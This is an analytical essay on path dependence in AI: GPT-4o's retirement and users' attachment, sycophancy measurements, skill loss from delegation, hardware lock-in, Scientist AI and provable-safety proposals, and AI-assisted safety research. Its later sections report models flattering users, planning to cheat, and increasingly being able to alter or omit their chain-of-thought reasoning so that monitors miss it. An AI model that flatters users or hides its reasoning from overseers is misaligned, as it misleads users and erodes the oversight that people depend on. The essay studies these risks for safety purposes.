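On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users without a transition period. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes release notes explaining that old conversations would reopen in the nearest GPT-5 model. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day, in a statement that Willison also reproduced, Altman let Plus subscribers go back to GPT-4o and said OpenAI would watch how many did. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman then restored it for all paying users and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI removed it again.

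On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, which gave users 15 days' notice. The company said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to move their creative work and preferred the model's warmth. Newer models let users adjust their warmth, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for the withdrawal.

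The 0.1 percent figure understates users' attachment to GPT-4o, because people on the free plan could not choose it. If, for illustration, one user in 20 were paying, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. Businesses and universities could still use the model inside custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Companies whose software calls GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface can keep using it until January 14, 2027.

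### Whether GPT-5 was safer

OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy by scoring its answers for flattery and rewarding the less flattering ones. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the results in the first three rows below. The other rows come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for which clinicians rated answers in difficult conversations.

| Measure | GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o |
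|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on fixed test conversations | 0.052, down from 0.145 |
| Sycophancy in live use, free users | −69% |
| Sycophancy in live use, paying users | −75% |
| Undesired answers, emotional reliance (October version) | −42% |
| Undesired answers, psychosis, mania and similar (October version) | −39% |
| Undesired answers, self-harm and suicide (October version) | −52% |

Emotional reliance here means an attachment to the chatbot that leads users to neglect their real relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 percent of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment.

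The sycophancy figures deserve some caution, since a model trained to lower one score will usually do well on similar ones. The clinicians' ratings avoid that problem, although any two clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. At launch, GPT-5's main chat model produced more threatening hate speech and more sexually exploitative text than GPT-4o, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexually exploitative text to be of low severity.

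When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, it had no test of whether the replacement was safer with respect to emotional reliance. It built one after the launch, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in only 51 percent of the test's deliberately hard cases, while a version released on October 3 did so in 98 percent. In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which was more conversational. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the new chat model did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version. OpenAI has said that feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped GPT-5.1, so their preferences may have made GPT-5.1 slightly less safe, though the card does not establish the cause.

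Independent tests do not fully support either side of the dispute. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of the model that replaced it, and found about the same level of empathy in both. The newer model was better at recognising a crisis, but its advice was less safe. Sycophancy was still common a year after the switch, and developers can easily overcorrect for it. In *FIGS* (2026), a test built on long conversations, GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4 percent of the sycophancy scenarios. An instruction to put accuracy first cut that to 3.1 percent, but raised failures from 0.9 to 15.5 percent in a separate set of scenarios where some validation was appropriate.

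GPT-5 was probably less sycophantic than GPT-4o from the start, but the case that it handled emotional reliance better is convincing only for the October version.

### The users' case

The protesters had practical complaints as well as emotional ones. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 13 percent described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and 27 percent described a personal attachment. People had spent months learning which prompts worked and had arranged their projects around the results. One called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Many objected most to having no say, and posts that described the loss of choice more strongly were more likely to invoke rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters thought but not how common their view was.

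Wu examined 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and concluded that a newer version is not necessarily an effective replacement for people who use the old one. The argument has some force, because OpenAI judged the successor by capability and safety scores, while these users valued habits and a manner of conversation that did not carry over. They also could not keep the model they knew by paying to use it through the programming interface. The last dated version there is from November 2024, and OpenAI withdrew the interface's link to the later ChatGPT version four days after the retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes people trying to build their own versions in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

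VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports the opposite view of the campaign, that users resisted GPT-4o's retirement because it had become so good at pleasing them. This is probably partly true, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because it ignores the illustrator or novelist whose working method stopped functioning overnight. Users' loyalty is poor evidence that the model was either safe or unsafe.

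### Why GPT-4o lost anyway

Users delayed GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT by 190 days. They did not delay its successor much, since GPT-5 became the default at once and most people stayed with it. A minority found it hard to switch, but this falls short of lock-in, in which the old technology would have remained dominant.

OpenAI had unusual control over both GPT-4o and its successor. It ran GPT-4o on its own servers, so people couldn't keep copies of it as they had kept copies of GPT-2. It also sold the successor and could make it more like GPT-4o, as it did when it made the newer model warmer. From September 2025, it sent sensitive messages to GPT-5 or a reasoning model even when the user had selected GPT-4o, which reduced the risk before GPT-4o was withdrawn. People using GPT-4o also gained little from others using it, whereas a railway gains a great deal from using the same gauge as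 its neighbours.

None of this would help a safer chatbot made by another company, because that company could not change ChatGPT's default. OpenAI's control over the default would also let it replace a safer model with a riskier one.

A withdrawal date announced well in advance, like the phase-out dates for HCFCs, would have given users time to adapt and placed little burden on OpenAI. The company has since moved in that direction. Its *Model Release Notes* show that in May 2026 it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

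### Reliance that feeds on itself

Losing the ability to work without AI is different from losing GPT-4o, which a user can replace with another model. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models how people could lose that ability even if each decision to use AI looks sensible.

A person faces a stream of similar tasks, hands a share p of them to AI and does the rest alone. The person's skill θ and the AI's skill θ_a both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect work. The two quantities change at these rates:

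skill: θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

reliance: κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

In the first line, practice on the remaining tasks raises skill, while delegation lets it decay at a speed set by Δ. In the second, people compare their own errors with the AI's. They delegate more when the AI does better and less when it does worse, and κ sets how quickly they respond.

The paper's default settings are θ_a = 0.5, Δ = 2 and κ = 3. Suppose two people both start with a skill of 0.5, the same as the AI's, but one delegates 25 percent of tasks and the other 40 percent. Solving the equations numerically gives these paths, with time in the model's own units:

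| Time | Light user: skill | Light user: tasks delegated | Heavy user: skill | Heavy user: tasks delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.50 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 15% | 0.40 | 54% |
| 8 | 0.76 | 3% | 0.18 | 96% |

For someone with this skill, the tipping point is delegating one third of tasks to the AI. If they delegate less, practice makes them better than the AI, which gives them a reason to delegate even less. If they delegate more, their skill falls, the AI looks better by comparison, and they delegate still more. The only two stable outcomes are that the person has full skill and delegates nothing, or has no skill and delegates everything.

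Better AI makes the second outcome more likely. If the AI's skill were 0.8, the tipping point for these two people would be no higher than 11 percent, and both would lose their skill. The loss can stay hidden for a long time, because anyone who starts out worse than the AI gets better results at first by using it.

The two outcomes exist only because how much people rely on the AI depends on the results. If an employer held delegation at 25 percent, skill would settle at 0.60 wherever it started, and at 40 percent it would settle at 0.43. A rule that reserves some work for people therefore removes the tipping point as well as slowing the decline.

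Huang and Vishnoi did not fit their model to data on real people, and total loss of skill is an extreme result. When they let people in their model learn from the AI's answers, there are still two outcomes, but people keep some skill in the low one. They cite experiments in writing, programming and mathematics in which AI improved immediate results, but people remembered less or did worse once they lost access. These effects varied between users. Weak learning during an experiment is also different from an experienced worker losing a skill over several years, so the long-run prediction remains largely untested.

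Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that individuals, societies and nations are already becoming dependent in this way. They call this "AI lock-in" and worry about what happens if a service fails or a geopolitical conflict cuts it off. Their detailed scenarios are useful for planning but do not measure how much skill people have lost. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a collective version of the problem, in which each person gains by delegating with little checking while shared standards of evidence decline. Hila proposes that institutions set common norms for checking, because individuals acting alone have too little reason to check.

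This kind of dependence need not keep out a safer AI model. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided can still switch to a safer model, and may be glad to. But the dependence makes it harder to go without AI, so more of Acemoglu and Lensman's sectors would be stuck with it after a disaster. It can also hinder a safer successor if that system is less capable or relies on people to check its work, and people no longer have the skills to do their part.

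### Pilots and rigid installations

Companies face a more ordinary version of the problem when they build AI into their operations. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares installing AI fully now, running a limited pilot and deciding later, and waiting. Full installation earns money at once, but its cost is sunk, and the system may benefit from only part of later progress in AI. A pilot earns nothing directly but teaches the company how to use AI. A company that waits spends nothing but doesn't gain that knowledge.

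In Tewari's example, today's AI has a capability of 1 and installation costs 2. The company would earn 0.8 in the first period. If it expects capability to reach 1.8 and its installation captures 20 percent of that improvement, it will in effect be using AI with a capability of 1.16 in the second period. With learning from use and a discount factor of 0.95, installing now is worth

0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1.16 = −0.098.

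| Expected capability next period | Progress the installation captures | Install now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Faster progress makes AI more valuable but can also be a reason to commit later. When expected capability rises from 1.8 to 2.4, a rigid installation gains 0.11 and a pilot gains 0.61. The share of progress that an installation must capture to beat the pilot rises from about 48 to 73 percent.

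The pilot is worth running only if what it teaches still applies after the model changes. Knowing which cases need human judgement, or how to measure the quality of an answer, remains useful with a new model, unlike tricks that work only with one model's interface.

The numbers are illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. The model also leaves out harm to outsiders. If the next AI system is better mainly because it is safer for other people, a company that cares only about its own profit will not count that as progress. A flexible installation would still make it cheaper for a regulator or supplier to move the company to the safer system.

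### How easily companies can change models

A language model looks much easier to replace than a reactor. A program sends it text and receives text back, so switching models may need only a small edit, and AI can now help with any other changes. OpenAI suggests that customers ask Codex, its coding agent, to move their projects to a recommended replacement. It also retires models quickly, and will remove GPT-5 from its programming interface on December 11, 2026, 16 months after launch. A supplier that retired models this soon would struggle to keep its customers if every switch did them serious damage.

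But the model is only part of an installation. Some companies have fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on their own examples, and they will lose those versions when OpenAI shuts down the original in January. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models. It has also been closing Agent Builder, a tool some customers used to build their systems. A coding agent can rewrite the program, but somebody still has to decide whether the new model's answers are good enough. OpenAI advises companies to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the results before they switch.

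Moves from one OpenAI model to the next are also weak evidence of how easily companies can leave OpenAI, or of how much coding agents would save them if they did. The same kind of agent could, however, rewrite a system for a competitor's model.

Tewari's model does not allow a company to install twice. If it did, and AI cut the cost of each installation in Tewari's example from 2 to 0.5, then with expected capability at 1.8, installing now and reinstalling next period would be worth 1.54, compared with 1.46 for the pilot. The advice would change from committing late to committing now and replacing the system later. The break-even cost is about 0.6, so AI would have to cut the total cost of installation, including coding, testing and retraining staff, by roughly 70 percent.

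Savings on that scale would make any particular model easier to replace, including with a safer one. But they could also increase dependence on AI in general, because engineers who leave every migration to an agent get less practice with the systems they would have to run without an agent.

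## Transformers, GPUs and proposals for safer kinds of AI

A company that switches AI suppliers usually gets the same kind of AI. Nearly all frontier language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and developers train them on similar chips. A safer kind of AI would have to compete with all of these models, and with the software and skills that people have developed for them.

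### Why GPUs suit transformers

A transformer divides text into short pieces called tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. It then repeatedly revises each list with information from earlier tokens, in a step called attention. In "the pump failed because its seal cracked", the list for "its" should draw heavily on "pump". The weight that one token's list gives to another's is proportional to

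e^(q·k/√d),

where the model computes q from the first token and k from the other, each a list of d numbers, and q·k is the sum of the products of their entries. Training adjusts how the model computes q and k until the weights help it predict the next token.

For a text of 1,000 tokens, each attention step needs about 500,000 of these comparisons. None depends on the result of another, so a chip can do them all together as one large matrix multiplication. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is built for this kind of work, with thousands of small processors that do the same simple arithmetic on different numbers at once. An ordinary processor handles more complicated instructions, but only a few at a time.

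### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, describes how research ideas can succeed because they suit the available chips and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example comes from neural networks, the family that includes transformers.

According to Hooker, researchers had invented the standard method for training neural networks by 1963 and applied it to deep image-recognition networks by 1989. But ordinary processors could not train networks with many layers, because they spent too much time moving numbers to and from memory. Most AI researchers worked instead on systems of logical rules, which suited the programming languages they already used. Several teams built special chips for neural networks, but too few people bought them to pay for improved versions.

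The breakthrough came in the 2000s, when researchers began training neural networks on GPUs, which were designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Gamers had paid for the development of these chips, much as the US Navy had paid for the early development of light-water reactors.

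Hooker thinks newer designs face the same obstacle. Capsule networks, for example, were meant to recognise rotated objects better than standard image networks do. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips, because some of their steps were not matrix multiplications.

A few unusual steps can make a design uncompetitive. Suppose that 90 percent of its calculations are matrix multiplications and that the chip does the other 10 percent 50 times more slowly. The run then takes 0.9 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 times as long as it would if the chip did every calculation at the faster speed. To be cheaper to run than a transformer, the design would have to use less than about a sixth as many calculations.

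### Did transformers win on merit?

On the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe a feedback loop in which chips suit certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and manufacturers then build even more specialised chips for them. Programmers in turn write tools for the chips people own, and students learn the tools employers use.

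The economics of chipmaking strengthen this loop. In 2020 Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million over two to three years, and said a chip pays for itself only if it is used for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design chips for models that already sell. Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, reported about $115 billion in data-centre revenue for the financial year that ended in January 2025, so it had ample money to improve chips for its existing customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage step by step instead of writing one token after another. This example is fairly weak because text diffusion models also consist mostly of matrix multiplications.

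Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also give the opposing view, which they associate with the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that the methods that make the best use of more computing power eventually outperform the others. On this view, transformers succeeded on merit, and everyone progresses faster by improving the same hardware.

The transformer's quality and its fit with GPUs are overlapping explanations for its success. Transformers replaced recurrent networks, which read text one token after another, partly because a GPU can process all the tokens of a training text at once. This efficient use of computing power was a real merit, but it depended on the hardware being GPUs. Nobody has made a comparable investment in chips suited to a rival design, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

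Today's hardware is also less restrictive than the idea of a hardware lottery suggests. GPUs succeeded in AI because Nvidia had made a graphics chip programmable enough for scientific work, and the same flexibility helps later AI designs. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also create a market for uncommon hardware by writing algorithms for it. The lottery is still a serious obstacle to a safer AI that cannot use matrix multiplication efficiently, but the best-known proposals can, and their difficulties lie mostly in training and verification.

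### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, an AI without goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the risk of unwanted goals to two parts of current training. Imitating human text may teach a model human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning, including RLHF, then rewards answers for their effects on people, which favours models that steer people over models that inform them.

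Scientist AI would instead estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its developers would first label its training text by source. If a company announces that its drug works, the data would record only that the company said so, and the model would have to estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Only direct measurements, proofs and computed results would count as observed facts.

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose that 30 percent of new drugs work, and that companies call a drug effective 90 percent of the time when it works and 60 percent of the time when it does not. A model that imitates company announcements would call a new drug effective in

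0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 69 percent of cases.

A model that treats an announcement as evidence would put the chance that the drug works at 0.27/0.69, or 39 percent.

For harder questions, a component called the Explainer generates statements relevant to the answer, such as "the trial was too small to detect side effects". The main model, the Predictor, estimates the probability of each statement and averages over them. The statements are in ordinary language, so people can read them alongside the answer.

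The main safety requirement is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers. It may predict that publishing a forecast of a bank's failure would cause a run on the bank, but nothing in its training favours forecasts that cause or prevent one. This rules out RLHF and any other training on real-world results. If a user needs the system to act, separate code that people can inspect carries out the action.

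That code includes a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor compares the odds of harm if the answer is released with the odds if it is withheld. The system withholds the answer if the logarithm of the ratio exceeds a limit, α. If releasing an answer raised the chance of harm from 0.1 to 1 percent, the odds would rise about tenfold and the logarithm would be 2.3, so the system would withhold the answer if α were 1.

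Bengio and colleagues' central result concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all possible Predictors that do equally well in training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

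How reassuring the formula is depends on the values of C and R, which nobody has measured for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, or very large ones, in the guardrail's estimates. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harm. Both arguments are plausible, but, as they acknowledge, a neural network might still contain information that never appears in its stated explanations. The arguments also don't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The last omission matters because many customers want AI that acts.

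The 2026 paper makes a mathematical case for a system that LawZero is still developing. For instance, it specifies what the labelling of text must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it.

LawZero started this work with $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts the shares at C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. Gans recommended this kind of public support for neglected designs, but the sum is small compared with the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre business, which at its 2025 rate would exceed it in less than a day.

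LawZero expects Scientist AI to serve both as a guardrail for today's frontier models and as an alternative to them. The guardrail role gives it a way into the market without outperforming those models at everything. But TRT World quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so even this role would require training on the scale of frontier AI. A successful guardrail could also make existing agents more attractive and reduce demand for a replacement.

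### Safety by proof

Another group of researchers wants guarantees about what an AI system does, regardless of how it was trained. In 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for AI that is "provably aligned with human values" (quoted in Nielsen, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, 2024). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell and Bengio, divides the task into three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions avoid those outcomes.

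For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model would describe the lines, generators and possible faults, and the specification might be that no line may overheat. An ordinary neural network could propose each action, and the verifier would allow it only with a valid proof that no line will overheat, or that the chance of overheating is below some limit.

The proof covers only the model of the grid. If the proven risk is one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits something important, the proof can at best guarantee that the overall risk is no more than about 1 percent. Scientist AI has a similar weakness, because its guardrail relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm.

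AI systems have become good at writing proofs that computers can check, which helps with the verifier but much less with the specification. Engineers can define an overheated line precisely, but nobody has a comparable definition of manipulating a user or giving dangerous advice. The approach therefore looks most promising for machines and software with clear limits, and much less so as a replacement for general-purpose chatbots. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency allocated £59 million to this kind of research through its Safeguarded AI programme.

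Both proposals would keep a good deal of today's technology.

| Part of today's AI | Scientist AI | AI with safety proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and data centres | Keeps | Keeps |
| Neural networks | Keeps | Keeps, to propose actions and proofs |
| Human text as training data | Keeps, with labels for sources | Can keep |
| Training to imitate text | Replaces | Can keep |
| Reinforcement learning on results | Replaces | Can keep, behind the verifier |
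| Testing as the main evidence of safety | Adds an argument about training and a guardrail | Replaces with proof where a specification exists |

The share of experience that carries over, as defined in the first section, is therefore fairly high for equipment and lower for training methods. Developers who have spent years improving reinforcement learning would lose much of that advantage by adopting Scientist AI.

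### Were language models a lucky path?

Developers found that language models solve harder problems if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. This had an unplanned safety benefit, because overseers can read the steps and sometimes catch a model planning to cheat. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, describes a July 2025 paper in which 41 researchers called this opportunity "fragile" and urged developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

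At first, models had little ability to disguise these steps. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers asked models to avoid certain words in their reasoning. When they told GPT-5.2 not to write "XOR", it used the word several times, noted the mistake and used it four more times. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking could control only 0.3 percent of its chains of thought that were 10,000 characters long.

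That changed within months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, in OpenAI's results for shorter reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 1.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 percent. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings included no written reasoning.

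Newer models also need less written working to solve problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without any. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40.

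In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 expert interviews, warned that oversight could erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

These tests mostly measure whether models can hide their reasoning when researchers tell them to, so they don't show that models routinely do so. OpenAI found that Astra triggered about half as many serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a fall in warnings is harder to interpret when the model has also become harder to monitor.

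Language models were probably a fortunate starting point because they let developers study the reasoning of capable AI before anyone could read it reliably from a network's internal numbers. But this advantage came partly from a weakness, since models wrote out steps they could not otherwise do. Keeping the same design does not preserve this advantage, and changes within the design could remove more of it. In an opinion column, Galetti points to versions that pass their intermediate results through the transformer several times before producing a readable token.

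Scientist AI could keep some of its reasoning readable by design, because the Explainer's statements are used to calculate the answer. If the statements do not support the conclusion, training penalises the mismatch. This would not make the reasoning readable when the Predictor answers directly, without the Explainer.

### What a new paradigm would inherit

Some people expect language models to reach a limit, after which AI would need a new paradigm, or basic approach. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that this would not delay the dangers by much. A new approach would probably still use neural networks and deep learning, so it would build on most of the same earlier work as today's models. It could also use existing data centres immediately. Alexander says developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT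 scaling up, which they would not have to do again.

Alexander estimates the timing with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. One version of the rule puts the chance that an era of age a ends within t more years at

t / (a + t).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so this gives a 50 percent chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25 percent chance within a little over five years.

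The rule is a crude guide because its only information about AI is the age of the last breakthrough. Alexander's stronger point about inheritance suggests that transformers are not locked in, since the most expensive assets would also be useful to a successor.

Alexander expects companies to avoid the risk of a new paradigm as long as language models keep improving with scale, and to try alternatives when progress stalls. A stall would give them a reason to try a more capable design, but not one whose main advantage is safety.

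Safety knowledge may also carry over less well than computing power. A new kind of AI could run on existing GPUs immediately, but if it did not reason in text, what developers had learned about reading chains of thought would be of little use. Capabilities could then advance quickly while developers had to redo much of their work on oversight.

### Changing the order of inventions

If safer designs do not arrive first on their own, governments and donors can try to speed them up. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues apply it to three kinds of helpful technology in *Differential technology development* (2022). Safety technologies modify a dangerous technology, defensive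 technologies limit its damage from outside, and substitutes serve the same purpose with less risk. Scientist AI would be a defensive technology if it were used as a guardrail, and a substitute if it replaced today's models.

Solar power is a good precedent for a substitute. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that the price of solar panels fell by 20 percent with each doubling of the total shipped, after a long period when they were too expensive to compete. Early support therefore led to later progress, as it would for technology B in Arthur's table.

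Speeding up a safer technology also needs less agreement than stopping a dangerous one. If 20 funding agencies each have an independent 5 percent chance of backing a project, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A useful project can therefore go ahead even if most agencies misjudge it. The same arithmetic makes dangerous projects hard to stop, because a ban fails if a single developer ignores it.

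Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can enforce the rules. Frontier AI needs large data centres, but many people want it and no single authority controls it. Substitutes and safety technologies do best when they act directly on the problem, people can easily judge whether they work, and researchers can build on existing technology. Researchers can build Scientist AI on existing technology, but judging whether it works is harder, because a long period without a disaster is weak evidence that a disaster was unlikely.

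Deciding what counts as a safer technology is also difficult. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive but could make its owner more willing to strike first. Bostrom's own 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early, because it could help protect people from dangerous nanotechnology. More recently, OpenAI developed RLHF as alignment research, and it then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Nielsen advises having independent assessors re-evaluate such projects regularly. That seems right for Scientist AI too, since an accurate predictor could help someone plan an attack.

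### If every important technology arrives eventually

The technological completion conjecture seems to make all this pointless. In Bostrom's (2009) version, which Sandberg quotes, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Sandberg calls this, in a sense, a denial of long-run path dependence.

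History gives the conjecture some support. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight with rotating screws, and helicopters appeared a few centuries later. None of the bans that Sandberg reviews has been fully effective. But some technologies have stayed rare or undeveloped for decades, including weapons designed to blind soldiers and militarily useful control of the weather. Nielsen compares bans to the lock on a front door, which is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

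The conjecture also concerns capabilities rather than particular designs. Computers need some kind of switch, for example, but it can be a relay, a vacuum tube or a transistor. If the conjecture is true, people will eventually build extremely capable AI, though not necessarily a transformer trained by reinforcement learning, and they will eventually learn to build safe AI if that is possible. The conjecture does not imply anything about which will come first, or whether people will adopt the safe version once it exists.

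The order in which technologies are invented can matter a great deal, even if the same ones are invented in the end. Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed vaccines before long sea voyages. Vaccines could then have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas, whereas the vaccines developed later could not help those who had already died.

### When a delay becomes permanent

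A temporary delay to a safety method can have permanent effects, most clearly if humanity goes extinct before the method arrives. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there are other ways this can happen. He focuses on effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and that predictably change how good that future is.

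MacAskill expects advanced AI to remove several of the things that have always ended regimes. An AI that enforces the rulers' constitution need not die when they do. Rulers could store copies of the AI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still followed the same rules. They might also be able to design loyal successors and prevent rebellions. If one country or alliance dominated the world, no outside rival could displace it.

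A ruler would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for 10 years, uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then for another 40. Suppose the chance of losing power is 20 percent in the first period and halves in each one after that. The chance of staying in power forever is then

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 65 percent.

If the chance of ending stayed at 20 percent in every period, the chance of surviving ten periods would be only 11 percent, and it would keep falling towards zero after that. Past regimes resemble this second case, and MacAskill's argument depends on AI making the first one possible. No historical example can test this, so his view that such an event is reasonably likely within our lifetimes is mostly a judgement about future technology.

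His argument is about values and power, but it also applies to the choice of AI design. A regime that relied on a particular AI to enforce its rules would have a strong reason to keep it, even after engineers elsewhere had developed a safer one. This obstacle would grow as the regime became more secure, whereas ordinary obstacles to switching shrink as equipment wears out or migration tools improve.

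Suppose each year brings a 5 percent chance of such entrenchment, and a safer AI helps only if it arrives first. The chance that it arrives in time is 74 percent (0.95⁶) if it takes 6 years and 60 percent (0.95¹⁰) if it takes 10. The four-year delay therefore adds 14 percentage points to the chance that the safer AI never gets used. Without the risk of entrenchment, people would only have to wait four years longer for it.

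Slowing frontier AI could offset that loss. If entrenching power required more capable AI, and developers delayed that AI by four years, a safer AI that took 10 years to develop would again have a 74 percent chance of arriving in time. But the delay would help only if work on the safer AI continued at full speed, and that work may depend on the most capable models.

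## Using today's AI models to make later ones safer

Few people are trained to do safety research, so some developers hope that AI models will take over much of it. Today's models would then directly help make their successors safe. Holding back today's models would also mean going without that help.

OpenAI adopted this plan in 2023. Its "superalignment" team, which no longer exists, set out to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one. OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align more capable systems step by step.

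The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended a broader version in *AI for AI safety* (2025), which describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, AI that is safe to use speeds up safety work, which lets people safely use more capable AI. Besides alignment research, that work includes fixing software vulnerabilities, forecasting risks and helping rivals verify an agreement to slow down. If AI speeds up only the first loop, Carlsmith expects human safety researchers to run out of time.

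### What the plan needs

For the plan to work, the models have to be capable enough to help and trustworthy enough to rely on, and people have to be able to check what they produce. The first two requirements are in tension because a model capable of excellent safety research might also be able to escape human control, so people might have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could safely use it. Connor Leahy, who replicated GPT-2 in 2019, and his co-authors call this an ordering error. Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about AI, would rather wait until people have enhanced their own intelligence.

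Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of ability in which AI can greatly improve safety but cannot yet overpower humanity. If society can manage only a short slowdown, he suggests slowing down while AI is in that range, when it could make the most of the extra time. He admits that this invites scepticism, since developers who race ahead and promise to slow down at the last moment may not do so.

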